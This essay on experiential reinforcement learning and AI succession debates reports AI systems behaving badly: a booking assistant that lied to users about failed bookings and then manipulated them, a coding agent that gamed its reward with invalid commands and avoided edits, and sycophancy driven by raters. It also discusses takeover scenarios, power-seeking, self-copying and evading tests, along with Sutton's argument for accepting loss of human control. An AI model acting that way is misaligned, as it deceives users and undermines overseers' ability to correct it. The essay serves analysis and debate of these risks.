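The raters' bias is the same in all three cases. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, rewards often favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour drifted as a result. They derive the smallest penalty that would stop agreement from increasing. The effect nearly disappears if the starting model is already sure to correct the user.

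Raters may not be very biased towards agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements and found that people chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The differences were often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found flattery in models that had only been pretrained, though another researcher couldn't reproduce this with OpenAI's models. So ratings are probably not the only cause of flattery.

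Two of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' other results are less reassuring for agents that serve one person. When users made mistaken moral claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, but −2.3 points in a collection designed to study the values of people in five countries. Silver and Sutton's users would be in much the same position as the Chatbot Arena voters. The researchers also gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points without any further training. A lifelong assistant would have a far more detailed profile.

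Williams and colleagues, whose models learned to manipulate the few users open to it, also trained a ticket-booking assistant that learned to tell ordinary users their booking had succeeded when it had failed. Its booking software kept failing, users couldn't see this, and those who were told about an error tended to give bad ratings.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking people out of their trips, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Mixing in standard safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong.

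The experiments used small models and simulated users, so they show what can happen but not how often it would. Training over longer conversations was too unstable to show whether far-sighted models would manipulate people more. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A personal assistant is rated by the person it has the most information about, so it could learn tricks that work on that person in particular. This concern applies directly to the bi-level scheme.

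The best evidence for Silver and Sutton comes from Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe updating the company's coding agent as often as every five hours, with rewards based on how programmers respond to it. In one test, its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

The agent also found two ways to cheat. Jackson and colleagues say that each attempt to cheat becomes, in effect, a bug report. Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. The engineers began counting these as failures. Later, the agent learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making far fewer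 edits and changed the reward again.

Here trial-and-error correction worked with real users, much as Silver and Sutton hope it will. But the corrections came from Cursor's engineers rather than from an automatic process that maximised user satisfaction. The engineers knew what the agent was for and could recognise a problem that its reward did not capture.

### Where the scheme could work

Cursor's job was also easy in some respects, because the drop in edits appeared on a chart, programmers could undo a bad edit, and the agent had no influence over the engineers who set its reward. Silver and Sutton's scheme would probably work well in other jobs with these features. For example, if an independent board sets and marks the Spanish exam, a bad tutor can't alter the bad marks that result, and the student loses only some time and money. The tutor's reward should depend much more on the exam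 than on the student's satisfaction, because students enjoy easy lessons.

The health agent is a much harder case. Its user can't feel an artery narrowing and may not find out for ten years, by which time the damage is permanent. Meanwhile, the user talks every day to the agent whose reward depends on their ratings. It would help if a doctor who never deals with the agent judged its results, using blood tests from an independent laboratory. This would bring back expert judgement without the weakness Silver and Sutton object to, since the doctor would judge what happened to the user, not whether the advice sounded sensible.

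Such protections depend on what the agent can do. A tutor that can only send messages about Spanish verbs can't change an exam result, but one that controls money might bribe or threaten the examiner, as Byrnes imagines. Users also can't correct a mistake after an agent has shut down a hospital's power or copied itself to computers they don't control. An agent that powerful would need a safe reward before it started work. Silver and Sutton's scheme gives no way to ensure this, and Byrnes wrote in 2025 that nobody else had one either.

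## What do the pioneers of reinforcement learning think about the risks?

Sutton helped write the proposal that Byrnes criticises, so one might expect him to argue that people can keep experiential agents under control. Mostly he argues something else, that people will eventually lose control and that this may well be good. It helps to separate three questions:

1. Will AI that learns from experience become more powerful than people?
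2. If so, can people keep control of it?
3. If they can't, would that be bad?

LeCun and Sutton have both been calm about AI, but for different reasons. LeCun's calm in 2024 rested mostly on his answer to the first question, because he thought nobody had even a hint of a design for something smarter than a cat. Sutton answers yes to the first question and, in the long run, no to the second, so his calm depends on his answer to the third.

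### Four steps to succession

Sutton uses the word "succession" for power passing from present-day humans to AIs or to humans whom AI has augmented. He told Patel in September 2025 that it is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
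3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton called all four steps in his argument for succession "clear and sure to happen", and Patel accepted them, but they deserve more doubt. If each step had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Succession would then be likely but far from inevitable.

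The first step is an accurate description, but people have limited dangerous technologies without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Cold War, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. AI is harder to contain, because anyone can copy software and many people want to buy it. Still, Sutton's argument holds only if coordination fails permanently. He also campaigns against the central control that would make coordination more likely to succeed, so he is partly predicting that his own political views will prevail.

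In the second step, "working out how intelligence works" could mean learning how to build a capable system or understanding what that system has learned. Developers have already built capable language models without understanding what they have learned, and Sutton described these models to Patel as "so uncontrolled, so unknown". Building capable systems is enough for succession, but the pride Sutton takes in succession also depends on understanding them. He says that people can make children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas they will understand the AIs they design and be able to change them. An agent built on his OaK architecture would form its own abstractions from its own experience. Its designers would understand the learning algorithm, but not necessarily what goals the agent had developed.

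The third step is the strongest. AlphaGo Zero far surpassed the best human players, and nothing suggests that human ability is a natural limit in other domains. The timing is much less certain. In a June 2025 lecture at the National University of Singapore, Sutton suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades (NUS, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025).

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which links intelligence to power. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, which supports the link when the gap in intelligence is huge. But the link is much weaker among people. For example, the cleverest physicists rarely run governments.

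Power could still shift gradually, without any violence. Suppose AIs control 0.1% of the world's wealth, and the ratio of their wealth to people's grows by 10% a year. They would control more than half of all wealth in the 73rd year. But this happens only if the AIs keep what they earn. If the law treats them as property, the money goes to their owners, and power passes to a small group of people instead. Very intelligent AIs might find a way around the law, but whether they would try depends on the goals their developers gave them. The system that Bengio and colleagues propose would be highly intelligent and, if it worked as they intend, wouldn't seek power.

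### From inevitable to welcome

In the abstract for his February 2026 talk at UCLA, Sutton moves directly from prediction to advice. He writes that people can see AI as the universe's inevitable next step, "in which case" they should embrace it.

Even if succession is bound to happen, it doesn't follow that people should welcome it or stop taking precautions. Everyone will die, but that is no reason to celebrate death or stop wearing a seat belt. People may still affect when succession happens, which AIs take over, and how those AIs treat them. Sutton accepts at least part of this. He told Patel that there could be good outcomes and bad ones. That is more guarded than his prediction in Singapore three months earlier that the result would be an "unalloyed good".

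He has other reasons for welcoming succession. He told Patel that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building intelligence would be a great success for that effort. He thinks it would also begin a new stage of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and he thinks people should avoid feeling entitled to have the future their way just because they were here first.

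Understanding intelligence is a reason to be pleased with the research, but people could understand it and still decide not to hand over power to it. The claim that AI would begin a new stage shows only that the change would be large. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs also began a new stage of life on Earth, and the dinosaurs had no reason to welcome it. Sutton's warning about entitlement has some force against anyone who wants humans to run the universe forever, but much less against people who only want to go on living.

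### Patel's objection

Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or see them as strangers and be horrified. He made a similar comparison with having children in an interview for a *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* summarises. The essay's author, Price, calls people with this attitude "cheerful apocalyptics".

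Patel replied that kinship doesn't settle the matter. Nazis were human too, he said, and we'd be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. Likewise, he said, a Russian in the early 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was doing badly, but would still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it.

Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. (His August 2024 episode of the podcast The Trajectory is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.) That is a fair complaint about politics, but even a dictator needs soldiers, workers and tax collectors, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. If AIs did all of these jobs, ordinary people would lose that influence too.

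Patel then suggested treating AI as parents treat a child. Sensible parents try to give their son good values in case he ends up with power, even if they don't plan for him to become president. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents can still raise honest children, and developers could likewise aim for an AI that tells the truth and refuses harmful requests. Sutton's question is a good objection to writing down a complete moral code, but not to Patel's more modest aim.

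Sutton partly agreed, but added the condition that change should be voluntary, "rather than imposed on people". He called this a very important point, and it is probably the best protection he offers, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If succession will happen whatever people want, they can't really refuse it. Each person might be free to decide whether to augment their own brain, but those who declined would still live in a world run by other people's AIs. Keeping the change voluntary would also require someone with enough power to stop people or AIs from forcing it on others, and Sutton distrusts that kind of power.

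### Decentralised cooperation

On 11 September 2025, about two weeks before Patel released their interview, Sutton called fear of AI exaggerated in his opening-day speech in Shanghai. According to the Shanghai government's summary, he presented the same four steps in that speech. He also proposed "decentralized cooperation" as a sturdier alternative to giving everyone a common purpose, and said it could help both humans and AI flourish.

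He had explained his political reasons for this more fully in Singapore, where NUS quotes him as saying, "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control." He worries that central authorities will take too much power and abuse it, or slow everything down. He called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world". The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, gives its research away so that no country can control it.

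The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and many people who fear AI share it. A company or government that alone controlled a superintelligence could do what it liked to everyone else. But this worry is about who should control AI, and an AI can have bad goals no matter who builds it. Many safety measures also don't need a central authority. For example, Byrnes mainly asks Silver and Sutton to publish a detailed reward function so that others can look for flaws in it.

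Sutton also told the Singapore audience that the dangers of AI are the fault of people. He would leave the AIs as they are and change their surroundings, because he thinks AIs that learn where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate. Leibo's experiment gives this some support, since his agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

The trouble is that an AI's own growth can change what is rational. Suppose an AI deals with people every year, and cooperating is worth 3 points a year to it. If it betrays them, it gets 5 points that year, but they refuse to deal with it afterwards and it gets only 1 point a year. With a discount rate of 0.9:

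cooperate forever: 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30  
betray: 5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14

So it cooperates. Now suppose it becomes able to run mines, factories and power stations without people, and can earn 4 points a year alone:

betray: 5 + 0.9 × 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 41

Byrnes supports this argument with the example of Europeans who could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. He contrasts this with working adults, who could work together to take what belongs to their pets and their frail, retired parents, but don't because they like having them around. Byrnes wants AIs to care about people in this way, so that people are still safe when they have nothing left to trade.

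Somebody has to write the reward function in reinforcement learning, so developers can't really leave the AI alone and change only its surroundings. Sutton told Patel that the reward is arbitrary and could be winning for a chess program or getting nuts for a squirrel. He would also add some reward for understanding the environment better. Developers have therefore already chosen much of what an agent will pursue before its surroundings affect it.

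### AIs as citizens

Sutton's objection to controlling AI is partly moral. At a 2023 conference in Toronto, which Rifat reported on in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, and said that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. He also argued that alignment between people and AIs needn't be perfect, since people with different goals manage to live together.

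If AIs turn out to have interests of their own, the moral point is serious, however dangerous they are. The comparison with citizens is weaker. People with different goals live together partly because no one person can overpower all the others, but a superintelligence might be able to. Sutton also would not give this freedom to systems such as self-driving cars, presumably because he regards them as tools and not minds. But a much more capable agent could do far more damage than a car.

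On the same panel, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said the historical record has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Rifat reports that Sutton agreed and said he wanted approaches that avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas's claim is hard to defend if it includes other species. Within a couple of centuries of arriving in New Zealand, people wiped out the moa, a giant flightless bird, by hunting it and clearing forest, which required no hostility towards it.

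Sutton does see one danger clearly, though it is a danger to AIs. He told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn about different subjects, such as Indonesia, and then absorb what they had learned. The imported knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals and take over the mind that absorbed it. "You can lose your mind this way," he said. He expects such corruption to become a big concern. It would also make it harder for agents to save time by sharing knowledge, as he hopes they will.

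This is close to Byrnes's fear for people, that a useful and apparently friendly agent may have goals they can't see. Sutton could point out that people will deal with AIs at arm's length and won't load them into their brains. But a country that lets AIs run its banks, army and power grid has also taken in something it can't easily inspect or remove.

### Does Sutton accept human extinction?

Sutton says he isn't arguing for human extinction. Byrnes believes him, but thinks his position is complicated, because he also describes extinction as a likely part of the future he hopes for. Byrnes explains this by saying that Sutton sees only two options. Either people build superintelligence as fast as possible, which may well lead to extinction, or a worldwide dictatorship prevents anyone from ever building it. Someone who believed this could choose the first option and still consider extinction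 bad. Byrnes calls the choice "outrageously false", since people could also try to build a superintelligence motivated to treat them well. He concludes that Sutton is mistaken but not "omnicidal".

The two options are Byrnes's reconstruction, though they fit Sutton's remarks about central control. Sutton sounded more hopeful for people in his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. When Alfred Lin asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, Sutton answered, "I don't think that's true at all," and said the world would become more exciting and interesting for them.

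Sutton apparently expects people to survive and enjoy what comes next, but some of his main reasons for welcoming succession don't depend on their survival or enjoyment. For example, he sees succession as a new stage of the universe, which it would be even if no humans were left to see it. This is a large part of why his critics don't find him reassuring.

### Silver and Barto

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Silver signed it, as did Andrew Barto, Sutton's former supervisor and co-author. Signing implies a belief that the risk deserves serious effort, but not any particular estimate of its size or view about how to reduce it.

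Silver is tentatively hopeful that people can keep control, as his remarks about user feedback and paperclips show. Byrnes is glad that Silver signed the statement but adds that "talk is cheap". Byrnes thinks Silver has put far less effort into the safety of experiential agents than he put into AlphaGo. The criticism is harsh, but the 2025 paper's few paragraphs on user feedback do little to disprove it.

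Barto has talked more about today's products. When he and Sutton won the Turing Award in March 2025, he told the *Financial Times* that it is wrong to release AI software to millions of people without safeguards, according to TechSpot. He and Sutton compared AI companies to engineers who build a bridge and test it by having people use it. In a joint interview with the Associated Press that month, Sutton dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as overblown. Barto disagreed and said people have to be aware of possible unexpected consequences.

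Barto's complaint about the bridge doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent. It is stronger for experiential agents, because an agent that keeps learning after release changes while people are using it. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether people could control such agents if they became much more capable than us.

### Russell and Irving

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, helped develop inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone wants by watching what they do. He also helped devise the off-switch game. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he warns that increasingly intelligent machines may do what people ask but not what they intend. He believes people might keep control if they build machines that, like the robot in the off-switch game, are unsure what people want.

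Russell has since supported much stricter measures. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Michael Cohen, Bengio and others argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, roughly the kind Silver and Sutton want to build. Their reason is that nobody could test such an agent properly. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, and in a test that doesn't, the agent may behave well only because it can tell that misbehaving wouldn't work.

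Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind on training AI from human preferences, is more pessimistic still. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has a method for calculating it.

| | Will AI become more powerful than people? | Can people keep control? | Would losing control be bad? |
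|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Yes, eventually (2025) | Not in the long run, and they shouldn't insist on it (2023, 2025) | Not in itself; outcomes could be good or bad (2025) |
| Silver | Expects superhuman agents (2025) | Perhaps, after much more research (2025) | Extinction would be (2023); no clear statement on peaceful succession |
| Barto | No clear statement | No clear statement; criticises releases without safeguards (2025) | Extinction would be (2023); no clear statement on peaceful succession |
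| Russell | People should prepare for it (2019) | Possibly, with a different design (2019) | Yes (2019) |
| Irving | At least 50% likely, by implication (2026) | Quite possibly not (2026) | Yes, it could kill everyone (2026) |

Sutton and Irving agree more than their moods suggest. Both take superintelligence seriously, and neither is confident that people will stay in charge of it. Sutton's calm comes largely from his values, such as his openness to change and his wish not to put humans at the centre of everything, rather than from a technical forecast that AI will be weak or easy to control.

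It also depends on the forecast that AIs will cooperate with people if the world gives them good reasons to. This is partly a technical claim about what such agents will learn to want, and Byrnes directly disputes it. Evidence could change the mind of someone who is calm because of this forecast, but probably not of someone who would welcome AI succession even if the AIs were indifferent to people.

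### Money and motives

Sutton said in Shanghai that some people and organisations benefit from fear of AI. That is true of Byrnes, Irving and Bengio, who all work on AI safety and whose work attracts more support when people are worried. Others benefit from calm, including Silver and Sutton, who both have companies to promote. Silver's investors include the British government, through a fund called Sovereign AI (2026).

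None of this explains their views very well. Sutton was already arguing for AI successors in 2023, well before he founded Oak Lab. He told Sequoia Capital that in 2003, when he thought he was dying of cancer, he kept doing research out of habit or perhaps vanity. There was little money in reinforcement learning then. Silver signed the extinction statement while working for a company that was trying to build general AI. He is also a member of Founders Pledge, a charity whose members commit to giving away part of what they make from their companies. This makes it less likely that money motivates him, but he could still want very much to be the first to succeed.

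Commercial pressure probably affects what founders do more than what they believe. A founder may sincerely worry about extinction and still find it hard to tell investors that the agents need another five years of safety research.

### How much is expertise worth here?

"There are no authorities in science," Sutton said in *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (2025), published on the day of his award. His expertise is most relevant to whether experiential agents will become more capable than people, because he has spent some forty years on the algorithms they would need. But it is limited even on that question, since predicting when a field will solve its open problems is a different skill from solving them, and he admitted to Patel that the success of neural networks at language surprised him.

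Experience with reinforcement learning is useful for judging how to control AI, but it isn't enough. It teaches people how agents exploit badly written rewards. But the agents these researchers built could not understand that someone might switch them off, let alone plan to avoid it. Controlling an agent that could do so is also a problem of computer security, law and politics. The experts also disagree, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's main textbook, gave different answers in the same interview.

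Whether losing control would be bad depends partly on facts, such as how the AIs would treat people, and an expert in agents may know something about those. It also depends on what matters, and inventing temporal-difference learning gives nobody special insight into that. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary. By that standard, the people who need to agree are the billions who would have to live with it, and almost none of them are experts in agents.
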